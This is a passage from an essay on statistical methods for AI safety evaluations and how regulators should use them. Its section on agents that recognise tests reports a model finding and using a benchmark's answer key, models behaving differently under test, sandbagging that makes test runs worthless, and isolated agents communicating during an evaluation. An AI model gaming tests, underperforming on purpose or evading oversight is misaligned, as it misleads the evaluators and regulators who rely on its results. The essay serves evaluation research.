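Before estimating any correlation, the evaluator has to decide what a trial is. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If each prompt is a trial, the exact 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If each of the four prompts drew at least one harmful response, the total could be from four to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. The harm rate per response was the one that mattered for release, because users receive individual responses.

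The conclusion drawn from a red-team campaign can reverse depending on what counts as one trial. Suppose an expert sends a hundred probes to a model, adapting each one to the last response, and never gets harmful output. If the probes are counted as a hundred independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. But each probe depends on those before it, and an idea that never occurs to the expert is missing from all hundred. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. With one failed trial, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is itself 95%, which rules out almost nothing. Five failed campaigns, each with a new operator and no shared notes, would lower the bound to 45%.

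Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour is to count probes as trials. Likelihood-ratio reporting is the best reporting method when there is only one campaign, because a positive control can show that one failure is strong evidence even though the upper bound is useless.

Automated runs can lose their independence too. In August 2026, METR found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated during an evaluation. An evaluator should check the logs for shared files and messages before using the number of runs in any formula.

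### A narrow interval around the wrong number

If an agent fails all of 500 independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 0.6%. Suppose a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions) would raise the rate to 10%. The bound is correct for the agent with the old scaffold but far too low for an attacker who has the better one. Another 500 failed runs with the old scaffold would halve the bound, moving it further from the attacker's actual success rate.

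Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much scaffolds matter, using about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. They asked how reliably a benchmark ranks what it is supposed to rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. For complete systems of model and scaffold, reliability was at least 0.935. For the underlying models it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, because some models do well with one scaffold and badly with another. However many tasks the evaluator adds, reliability for models on a benchmark cannot exceed

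V(model) / (V(model) + V(model × scaffold) / number of scaffolds)

where V(model) is the variance between models and V(model × scaffold) is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the ceiling is 0.67 with two scaffolds and 0.89 with eight. Most of the benchmarks in their main dataset had only two. Where limited scaffold coverage was the main source of uncertainty, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097.

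Hardy and colleagues studied rankings, but the problem affects capability thresholds more. A scaffold that helps all models equally leaves the ranking unchanged but could raise every model's score above the threshold.

Test results are therefore lower bounds on what a model can do, and Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how far below the truth they may be. The model places dangers on a scale of severity, and the evaluator reports the most severe one that any test detected. Suppose the tests have a constant sensitivity r per level of the scale. The chance of missing that an agent is d levels above a threshold is then

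exp(−r × d)

and the average shortfall is about 1/r levels. With r = 2, the evaluator would miss an agent one level above the threshold about 14% of the time. If agents improve beyond the most severe danger that the tests cover, the shortfall grows as fast as the agents do, and repeating the old tests does nothing to reduce it. Bova and colleagues concede that estimating the sensitivity accurately will usually be difficult, so the model explains the bias better than it measures it.

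An explicit prior can include the chance that the setup is too weak. Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds, an acceptable agent never succeeds, and a dangerous one succeeds 5% of the time. After 59 failures, the probability of danger is under 5%, and further failures take it towards zero. Now suppose the setup prevents one dangerous agent in five from ever succeeding. After 59 failures, the probability of danger is 19%, and further failures cannot bring it below about 17%.

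The likelihood ratio is likewise limited to 5 to 1, and an evaluator could report that limit. The exact test cannot include the allowance, so its p-value keeps falling, and the developer can only state in the text that the error rate applies to the tools used. The weakness of the explicit calculation is that "one in five" may be a guess. An evaluator without control models to support that figure should show the result for several values.

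### Agents that recognise the test

A model may also treat an evaluation differently from ordinary use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects recent evidence that models often recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. Newer models may recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

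Recognizing that it is being tested can raise a model's score as well as lower it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the form of some questions that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential (ED) as

ED = rate under test-like conditions − rate under deployment-like conditions

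They prove that one cannot determine an agent's ED from its average score. One agent might behave in some way whenever it sees signs of a test and never otherwise, while another behaves that way half the time in all conditions. Over an equal mix of test-like and other conditions, both score 50%, but their EDs are 100 percentage points and zero, respectively. More runs on the same mix would only confirm the 50%.

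The effect on a safety claim depends on what the claim is. "The model can do this" survives, because a success in a test is still a success. "The model does this 5% of the time" becomes a statement about tests alone, although knowing the direction of the ED may still provide an upper or lower limit for deployment. A claim that the rate is below a threshold can turn out to be the reverse of the truth. In Vishwarupe and colleagues' example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the developer claims that its rate in deployment is at most 10%. If the ED is −20 points, the true rate in deployment is

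5% − (−20%) = 25%

In this example, any suppression of more than five points would make the claim false.

For such cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE. The auditor writes down the exact claim, then builds a second version of the test that resembles ordinary use. Independent raters try to tell the two versions apart. The auditor runs the model on both, estimates the ED, and removes suspicious cues one at a time to see which matter. Finally, the auditor rewrites the claim to cover only what the results support.

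The audit needs many runs when the behaviour is rare. Distinguishing a rate of 5% under test from 10% in deployment, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% level, takes about 340 independent runs of each version. In dangerous-capability work the audit may be impossible, since an elaborate simulated attack may have no ordinary counterpart. Vishwarupe and colleagues call claims that cannot be audited "ED-undetermined", and treat them as weakened until someone finds better evidence.

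They applied TRACE only to published incidents and took no new measurements, and the 20-point gap is invented. The closest real evidence comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which trained models not to act covertly. The models acted covertly less often in tests after this training, but more often when the experimenters suppressed their reasoning about being tested. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models recognising the test. Suppressing that reasoning does not reproduce the conditions of deployment, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

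Deliberate underperformance would also make the number of runs nearly irrelevant. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. Every result then depends on that strategy, so all the results together can provide no more information about the model's safety than the strategy itself would, and the runs are so correlated that they amount to roughly one trial.

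A fixed-threshold report can limit its verdict to test-like conditions, as Vishwarupe and colleagues advise. But an official deciding about deployment needs some view of how likely a large gap between test and deployment behavior is. An explicit prior can express that view, as it does the allowance for a weak setup, but there is little data to base it on for now.

### When the tasks run out

Even a cooperative, well-equipped agent can be too capable for the tests. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

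log odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Locating h requires tasks that the agent often fails, and the best agents have left METR with few of these. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

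The wide interval still supports some conclusions. If a policy required action at eight hours, METR could say that Mythos Preview had exceeded the threshold, but at 40 hours the result would be inconclusive. An explicit prior could narrow the interval by assuming that the model followed the trend of its predecessors. The estimate would then depend heavily on that trend, making it poor evidence of whether progress has sped up.

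Both kinds of interval also depend on how difficulty is assumed to change with task length. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between human times of 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to linear elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. An interval calculated from the linear model does not include the error from assuming linearity.

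METR has since extended the measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Open-ended tasks extend the range of the test but need human judges, whose disagreements add error that a simple count of successes does not include.

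### Earlier models as a prior

Most models that evaluators test have predecessors, but a predecessor's results on the same test can make a very bad prior, even though they seem a natural choice. Suppose an older model had failed all 50 of its attempts at the Zero Energy network, and an evaluator had used the resulting Beta(1, 51) distribution as the prior for its successor. That prior gives 12 successes in 12 runs a probability of about one in 2.7 trillion. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a network where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. According to Engadget, AISI had also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

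A common remedy is to discount the old data. If each old failure counts as a tenth of a run, the prior becomes Beta(1, 6), but it still gives the 12 successes a probability of only one in 19,000. A mixture prior works better, for example one that puts 80% on the successor resembling the older model and 20% on a jump to an unknown level, represented by a uniform distribution. Twelve successes then have a probability of about 1.5%, and an evaluator who sees them will quickly stop relying on the older model's record.

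The mixture also reduces the testing needed when the successor keeps failing. It takes 13 clean runs to reach a 95% probability that the rate is below 5%, compared with 58 under the uniform prior alone. But most of that saving comes from the 80% weight, and a developer has an obvious reason to set it high. The weight should be based on how often past successors resembled their predecessors on comparable tests, and outsiders should be able to check that record.

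Results from an older model are most useful when the new model is a small revision and the tasks and tools are the same. Successes also predict the new model's abilities better than failures do. If the older model could break into a network, its successor probably can too, unless the developer has removed the ability. A failure may only mean that the older model had not yet gained the ability.

### Twelve out of twelve

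Statisticians have little to argue about in the Zero Energy results themselves. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether models can break in on their own, and one genuine success shows that they can. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts the 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate at 78%. After seeing those runs, a sceptic who started with a Beta(1, 99) prior, with a mean of 1%, would be over 99% sure that the rate is above 5%. The likelihood ratio for a rate of 10% over a rate of 1% is a trillion to one.

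All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they count as only one success in one trial when estimating the share of hardened networks that the model could break into. The 95% lower bound on that share is 5%. Zero Energy is also unusual in ways that more runs would not correct. Help Net Security reports that the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked a security team to respond to alarms. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection for login credentials because it did not work well in the simulation. On the other hand, better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. Whichever of the three conventions a report uses, an official judging the danger to a real company needs tests on other networks with active defenders.

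### What engineers learned from autonomous vehicles

Autonomous vehicles are a familiar example of the opposite case, a long clean record and a rare but serious failure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far such vehicles would have to drive to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the vehicles are no worse takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. The manufacturer would have changed the software many times by then, and strictly speaking the mileage count would restart with each version.

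A prior based on design checks and simulations could shorten the test, but few engineers can defend a complete probability distribution for such a small rate. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for safety-critical software, and Xingyu Zhao and colleagues later applied it to autonomous vehicles. It requires only a partial prior from the engineers, such as a 90% probability that the rate is below some target. The method then finds the complete prior least favourable to the safety claim among all those that fit the partial one.

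For the invented agent, suppose the evaluator commits to a probability θ that the success rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is below b. After n failures, the worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε, where a clean record is least probable for a safe agent. It places the rest at b, where a clean record is most probable for a dangerous one. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

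θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With ε at 1%, b at 5% and 50 failures, a starting probability of 71% guarantees a final probability of 95%. The reverse-Bayes calculation gave the same 71% for a choice between exactly 1% and exactly 5%. The conservative version extends this figure to ranges of rates, and nobody has to decide how probable each rate within them is. This removes much of the difficulty likelihood-ratio reporting has with ranges.

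In Kalra and Paddock's problem, the method requires fewer miles when the prior evidence is stronger. Engineers who start 90% sure that a vehicle's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate need about 76 million miles without a fatality to be 95% sure that it is below the human rate. If they start only 50% sure, they need about 300 million, slightly more than the frequentist demonstration requires.

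The commitment has to be stricter than the claim, because if ε equals b, both terms shrink equally and a clean record of any length leaves the probability at θ. A single success is a bigger problem. The worst prior can then place θ at a rate of zero, where a success is impossible, and the guaranteed probability falls to zero. Zhao and colleagues address this by adding a lower limit on the failure rate to the partial prior. With a limit of 0.1%, one success in 93 runs would still raise the evaluator's probability from 71% to at least 83%.

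Learned agents also cause problems for the standard method, which assumes independent runs and a test that can expose the danger. Suppose again that one dangerous agent in five never succeeds in the test, because of weak tools or deliberate underperformance. The guarantee after 50 failures drops from 95% to 85%. After 300 failures it drops to 38%, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would probably have succeeded by then, while an agent that hides its ability would not. To prevent this, the evaluator must also commit to something like a minimum probability that the agent cannot do the task at all, and justify it with evidence from outside the test.

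## Which form of report serves a regulator's decision

Even a regulator who knew exactly how probable it was that an agent is dangerous would have to decide whether that probability was too high. The answer depends on the loss ratio, L, which is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. Kaur compares the average cost of the two options after the test. Release is the better choice if

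P(dangerous) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a delay

which rearranges to

posterior odds of danger ≤ 1/L

The test result must therefore shrink the odds of danger to 1/(L × prior odds) of their starting value, or less.

For the invented agent, each clean run multiplies the odds that its success rate is 5%, as opposed to 1%, by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The number of clean runs needed for release is then:

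| Starting odds that the rate is 5% | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23 | 79 | 134 |
| Even | 56 | 112 | 168 |
| 3 to 1 | 83 | 139 | 195 |

At a loss ratio of 100, releasing the agent is justified only if the probability of danger is below about 1%. The developer's 50 clean runs are too few to meet that threshold for anyone in that column.

A tenfold increase in the loss ratio L adds only about 56 runs, so a regulator doesn't need a precise figure for it. L and the prior odds affect the number of runs only through their product, so two people can disagree about both and still agree on the test. For example, an official who starts at odds of 1 to 4 with a loss ratio of 400 needs 112 clean runs, as does one who starts at even odds with a loss ratio of 100.

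A risk model can provide a rough value of L. Suppose that releasing a dangerous agent raises the yearly probability of a serious attack from 2% to 8%, as in the earlier two-node network, and that an attack would cost $50 billion. The mistake then costs an average of $3 billion a year. If a needless delay costs $30 million, L is 100. Safeguards that stopped nine in ten attackers would cut L to 10, and a regulator who started at even odds would need 56 clean runs instead of 112.

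The rule also shows when testing can't settle the decision. Kaur usually compares a harm rate with half that rate. When the loss ratio L is 100 and the prior odds are even, justifying release on that comparison takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, which is large enough only for the 1% case. A weak test setup imposes a limit that more runs can't remove. If one dangerous agent in five can never succeed in the setup, the earlier ceiling of 5 to 1 applies, and at a loss ratio of 100 no number of runs justifies release unless the starting probability of danger is already below about 5%.

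At the other extreme, someone whose prior is below 1% needs no test. A developer that could choose its own prior could therefore avoid testing by choosing one below 1%.

### What a 5% test takes for granted

Any fixed test implies some combination of prior and loss ratio. The minimum test at the 5% level, 59 clean runs, gives a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favour of safety. Release after that result makes sense only if the loss ratio L times the prior odds of danger is at most 11. To justify release, a regulator who starts at even odds must believe that an unsafe release is at most 11 times as bad as a delay. One who believes it is 100 times as bad must have started with a probability of danger of about 10% or less.

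The choice matters a lot. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 agents, half with a 5% success rate and half with a 1% rate, and that an unsafe release is as bad as 100 needless delays.

| Policy | Dangerous agents released | Safe agents held back | Total cost, in delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after 59 clean runs | 2.4 | 22 | 265 |
| Release after 181 runs with at most four successes | 2.5 | 2 | 248 |
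| Release none | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Release after 181 runs with at most one success | 0.05 | 27 | 32 |

Both 5% tests do worse than refusing every agent without testing. The policy in the last row does better, and it is still a fixed-threshold test, with a significance level of about 0.1%. Supporters of fixed thresholds can adopt it without changing their method. They only have to accept that the 5% level needs justifying, as Lakens and colleagues already urged.

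A bare verdict also omits information the official needs. If the report states only that an agent passed the 181-run test, which allows up to four successes, the evidence favors safety by about 20 to 1. If the report also gives the number of successes, the evidence favors safety by about 1,700 to 1 for an agent with none, but only 2.4 to 1 for an agent with four. With L at 100 and even prior odds, the official should release the first agent and hold back the second, although both passed.

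### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The loss ratio takes harm into account, while a capability threshold refers only to what the agent can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might prohibit releasing a model if doing so would raise the likelihood of a certain amount of economic damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points.

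Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds. A capability threshold is only a stand-in for the harm people care about, and a company that sets its limit on harm in advance has less room to decide later that a convenient level of risk is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low ones. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is acceptable.

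This arrangement leaves out how sure the evaluator must be that a model is below the capability threshold, but a risk threshold can supply that too. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of a serious attack. In the network above, a dangerous agent adds six points, so the probability that the agent is dangerous can be at most one in 60. That is equivalent to a loss ratio of 59, and reaching it from even odds takes 99 clean runs. If a dangerous agent added 12 points instead, it would take 116. Since doubling the estimated harm adds only 17 runs, a regulator can use even a poor risk model to estimate roughly how long a test should be. The risk model can't show whether the 5% threshold was in the right place, which is the harder problem.

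Other industries set much stricter limits. American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure, so manufacturers have to argue from the aircraft's design and the failure rates of its parts. A regulator who set a comparable limit for AI would likewise have to accept evidence other than test runs, but AI developers have no equivalent list of parts and failure rates to reason from.

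### What laws and standards require

Current rules deal more with disclosure than with inference. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to addressing inference. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the chapter's third appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (it comes out the same when someone repeats the work). A developer could meet all three requirements whether it reported a p-value, a posterior or a likelihood ratio.

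In the United States, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws requires a particular statistical convention. An auditor in Illinois could check whether a company followed its own framework, but would have little to check if that framework only promises action when a model "may" be dangerous.

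NIST's two documents are more technical, and neither is binding. The draft behind *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offers practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the companion announcement, urges evaluators to use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. NIST's main example is a generalized linear mixed model, which jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. Evaluators can fit such a model with or without priors, although NIST itself shows 95% confidence intervals.

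NIST's most useful distinction for a regulator is between benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) and generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A regulator usually cares about generalized accuracy, since attackers don't restrict themselves to the evaluator's tasks. Its uncertainty intervals are wider because they also account for the chance selection of test questions.

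The international network's best-practice guide does not cover human uplift studies, red-teaming or interpretation, and it refers readers elsewhere for most issues specific to agents. It advises evaluators to check statistical power when choosing the number of test items. Power is a concept from the fixed-threshold tradition, but advice to plan a large enough test is not a recommendation to report a pass or a fail.

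A developer can therefore meet each of these requirements by using any of the three conventions or by reporting a score and a paragraph of judgement.

### From fixed tests to risk reports

Companies have mostly filled the gap with their own policies. The Trump administration has urged AI companies to police themselves on safety, ETV Bharat reports. OpenAI acts when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached its Critical level of cyber capability, which puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model is safe. But the phrase could describe a 2% probability that the model has reached that level or a 90% one.

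Anthropic's policy has changed more. Under the first version, from 2023, the company ran prespecified tests and kept a sixfold safety buffer below the level of concern. It dropped both in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The company also judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

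An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. The policy set no significance level for this decision, so "sufficiently far" had to express both how capable the model was and how sure the company was of that.

The third version, from February 2026, replaced the gate with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic uses these reports to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer approve each report. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risk anyway.

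A risk report can draw on everything the company knows, including evidence that no fixed test anticipated. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the policy no longer stops anything. It doesn't require the company to meet a standard before a release, and the company itself judges whether its argument for safety is good enough. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is more favorable. It finds the reports valuable for transparency, though still largely self-reported, and prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

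For a regulator, thezvi's objection is the more important one. A risk report could state the probability of danger and the loss ratio behind a decision, and an outsider could then dispute either number. A report that only argues in words that the benefits justify the risks leaves both numbers unstated. It also replaces the fixed threshold, which at least made it obvious when the company had crossed it.

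#### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard such lines are to draw. One way to meet it is a "dramatic acceleration", which the policy defines as a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The company must be able to "observe or expect" the doubling, which must plausibly come from automating research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, it would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

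Anthropic revised the wording of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The second revision addressed the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this would not count as meeting the threshold, and conceded that the threshold had been hard to apply.

On 10 November the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in documentation dated 9 November for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company concluded that the model had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation is about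 a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

The policy requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold. A company that had crossed it only because of expected progress might argue that no existing model triggers the review.

Because METR's interval for the acceleration included a doubling, a fixed-threshold test in November would have raised the alarm only if it had presumed a doubling. Acting on expectation is sensible, because precautions take time to build and the evidence arrives late. But the sentence in the filing gives no probability for "expect", so readers can't tell which standard Anthropic applied. If "expect" means "more likely than not", the company is treating a missed acceleration as no worse than a false alarm (a loss ratio of 1). If a missed acceleration is 100 times as bad,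 the company should have acted when the probability passed about 1%, which may have been much earlier.

### Who sets the prior

Drug regulators have had to decide who may choose a prior, and when. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), on trials whose main conclusion rests on a Bayesian analysis. The typical criterion for success is

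Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts and c is the required probability. For the invented agent, the counterpart is a probability greater than c that the success rate is below 5%.

FDA describes three ways to choose these numbers. The company running the trial (the sponsor) can set c so that an ineffective drug would succeed no more than 2.5% of the time, the usual limit for one-sided tests. If the prior accurately summarizes what people knew beforehand, the sponsor can treat the posterior as the actual probability that the drug works and ask whether the remaining chance that it doesn't is small enough. Or it can choose the criterion that minimizes expected loss, counting the harm of both approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one. These correspond to fixed-threshold reporting, explicit-prior reporting and the loss-ratio rule,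 and FDA is open to all of them in suitable trials.

A commentary on the draft, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), called it discouraging that the error-rate method came first, and pointed to an example by the statistician Frank Harrell in which mixing the two schools of reasoning led to a mess. For the invented agent, suppose a regulator lets each evaluator keep their own prior but sets c so that an agent with a 5% success rate passes at most 5% of the time. In a test that allows no successes, c is then about 98.6% for the Jeffreys prior, 95.4% for the uniform prior and 91.4% for the worried one. All three evaluators need 59 clean runs, so the priors no longer affect the verdict. This defeats the purpose of using a prior that contains real information, but it is harmless if the evaluator wanted Bayesian methods only for a complicated adaptive design, which is where FDA thinks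 the approach may fit.

#### Agreement before the trial

At FDA, the sponsor proposes the prior and has to persuade the agency to accept it. The sponsor writes the full prior and the reasons for it into the trial's protocol, and allows time for the two sides to agree on it. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary of the draft, recommends submitting these details before the trial begins.

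Several of the draft's precautions would transfer directly to AI. The sponsor should decide which earlier studies are eligible before searching for them, and should include evidence that gives grounds for scepticism, so that it can't build the prior from favourable results alone. It should simulate what happens if the new data contradict the prior, and state how many patients' worth of information the prior contains. For AI, the unit would be test runs. The worried prior, Beta(2, 20), is worth 22 runs and the more confident Beta(20, 200) is worth 220, so an official could see that the second would outweigh a 50-run test.

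The draft also warns about borrowing too much. When a drug already works in adults, the adult results alone would often meet the usual criterion for success in children, and would outweigh a small trial in children whatever its results. FDA therefore expects sponsors to discount the adult data. A developer who uses an old model's failures as the prior for a new model faces the same problem and has less justification for borrowing, because children's bodies resemble adults' more reliably than one generation of AI models resembles the next.

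Borrowing earlier data can work when those data are closely linked to the new case. The main analysis of the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product, and FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. Borrowing has a longer record in medical devices, perhaps because a new implant is often a modest revision of an old one. MedDeviceGuide counts about 47 devices approved with support from Bayesian statistics between 1998 and 2022, most for the heart and blood vessels or for bones and joints. FDA's 2010 guidance for devices has a section on when the agency should take part in planning a Bayesian trial.

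Negotiating each prior separately suits industries where trials take years. But AI companies release models every few months, so a regulator would probably have to publish a default prior for each kind of capability and let developers argue for a different one before testing starts.

#### The nuclear example

Nuclear regulation separates the two judgements more clearly. The regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate, and have consulted the public on what the limits should be.

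The prior comes largely from shared records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes industry-average failure rates for pumps, valves and other components as probability distributions. Analysts at a plant can use these as priors and update them with the plant's own history. No single operator controls the prior, and a plant with unusually reliable pumps has to show that with data.

AI has no such archive yet. A regulator could start one by collecting the results of every official evaluation, along with the tools and budgets used, and recording when later, better elicitation overturned an early verdict. Until that record exists, a default prior would rest mostly on judgement, and the regulator should say so when publishing it.

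The two British limits are also worth copying, because they make the decision less abrupt than a single cut-off does. A regulator could refuse release if the probability of danger is above 10%, allow it below 1%, and in between require safeguards, a limited release or more runs. Starting from even odds, the probability for an agent with no successes would fall below 10% after 54 runs and below 1% after 112.

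### Legal certainty and new evidence

A developer planning a release wants to know in advance what result will be enough, and a court reviewing a refusal wants to see that the regulator applied the same rule to everyone. Fixed thresholds clearly serve both needs better than a company's or an official's general impression of the evidence. They have much less of an advantage over a loss-ratio rule whose numbers are public, because the certainty comes from announcing the rule. If the regulator announces a loss ratio of 100, even prior odds and rates of 5% and 1%, every developer can work out that an agent needs 112 clean runs, plus about 40 more for each success.

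Such a rule also limits the error rate. The developer has to reach a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of safety, and an agent with a success rate of 5% has at most a 1% chance of ever producing that ratio, however long the test continues. This limit holds whether or not one accepts the regulator's prior. A regulator who started at odds of 1 to 4 would require a ratio of only 25, and the limit would be 4%. An official can therefore defend the decision to a sceptic of priors by citing the error rate, and to everyone else by citing probabilities and consequences.

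The regulator can also update the rule predictably as evidence comes in. Suppose that 10 of the last 40 agents of some kind exceeded the threshold. The prior odds would be 1 to 3, and a new agent would need 86 clean runs. If the figure rose to 20 of 40 the following year, a new agent would need 112. The regulator could revise the prior on a fixed date each year and apply the change only to tests that had not yet begun. A number of runs written into statute would be harder to correct, and AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy shows how soon a number can go out of date. It makes more sense for the law to require a published loss ratio and prior, and to let the regulator set their values.

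The developer would then need to report the counts for each task, the test conditions, its assumptions about dependence between runs, and the results from any control models. The regulator can use these to calculate the likelihood ratio and apply the official prior. The developer could add its own posterior, but the decision wouldn't depend on that or on a "pass" at a significance level the developer chose. The regulator would have more work to do, because it must employ people who can check a likelihood and must say publicly how many needless delays it would accept to avoid one unsafe release. Officials may find that figure uncomfortable to defend, but using a 5% test also commits them to one.

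A regulator may receive evidence that does not fit the formula, such as an intelligence report that attackers have found a better scaffold, or an account from a developer's staff that a model behaved differently outside the test. The law should let the regulator halt a release on such evidence, but require it to state within a fixed time which number the evidence changed (the prior, the loss ratio or the chance that the test misses a dangerous agent) and by how much. The developer could then contest that number or run the further tests it makes necessary.
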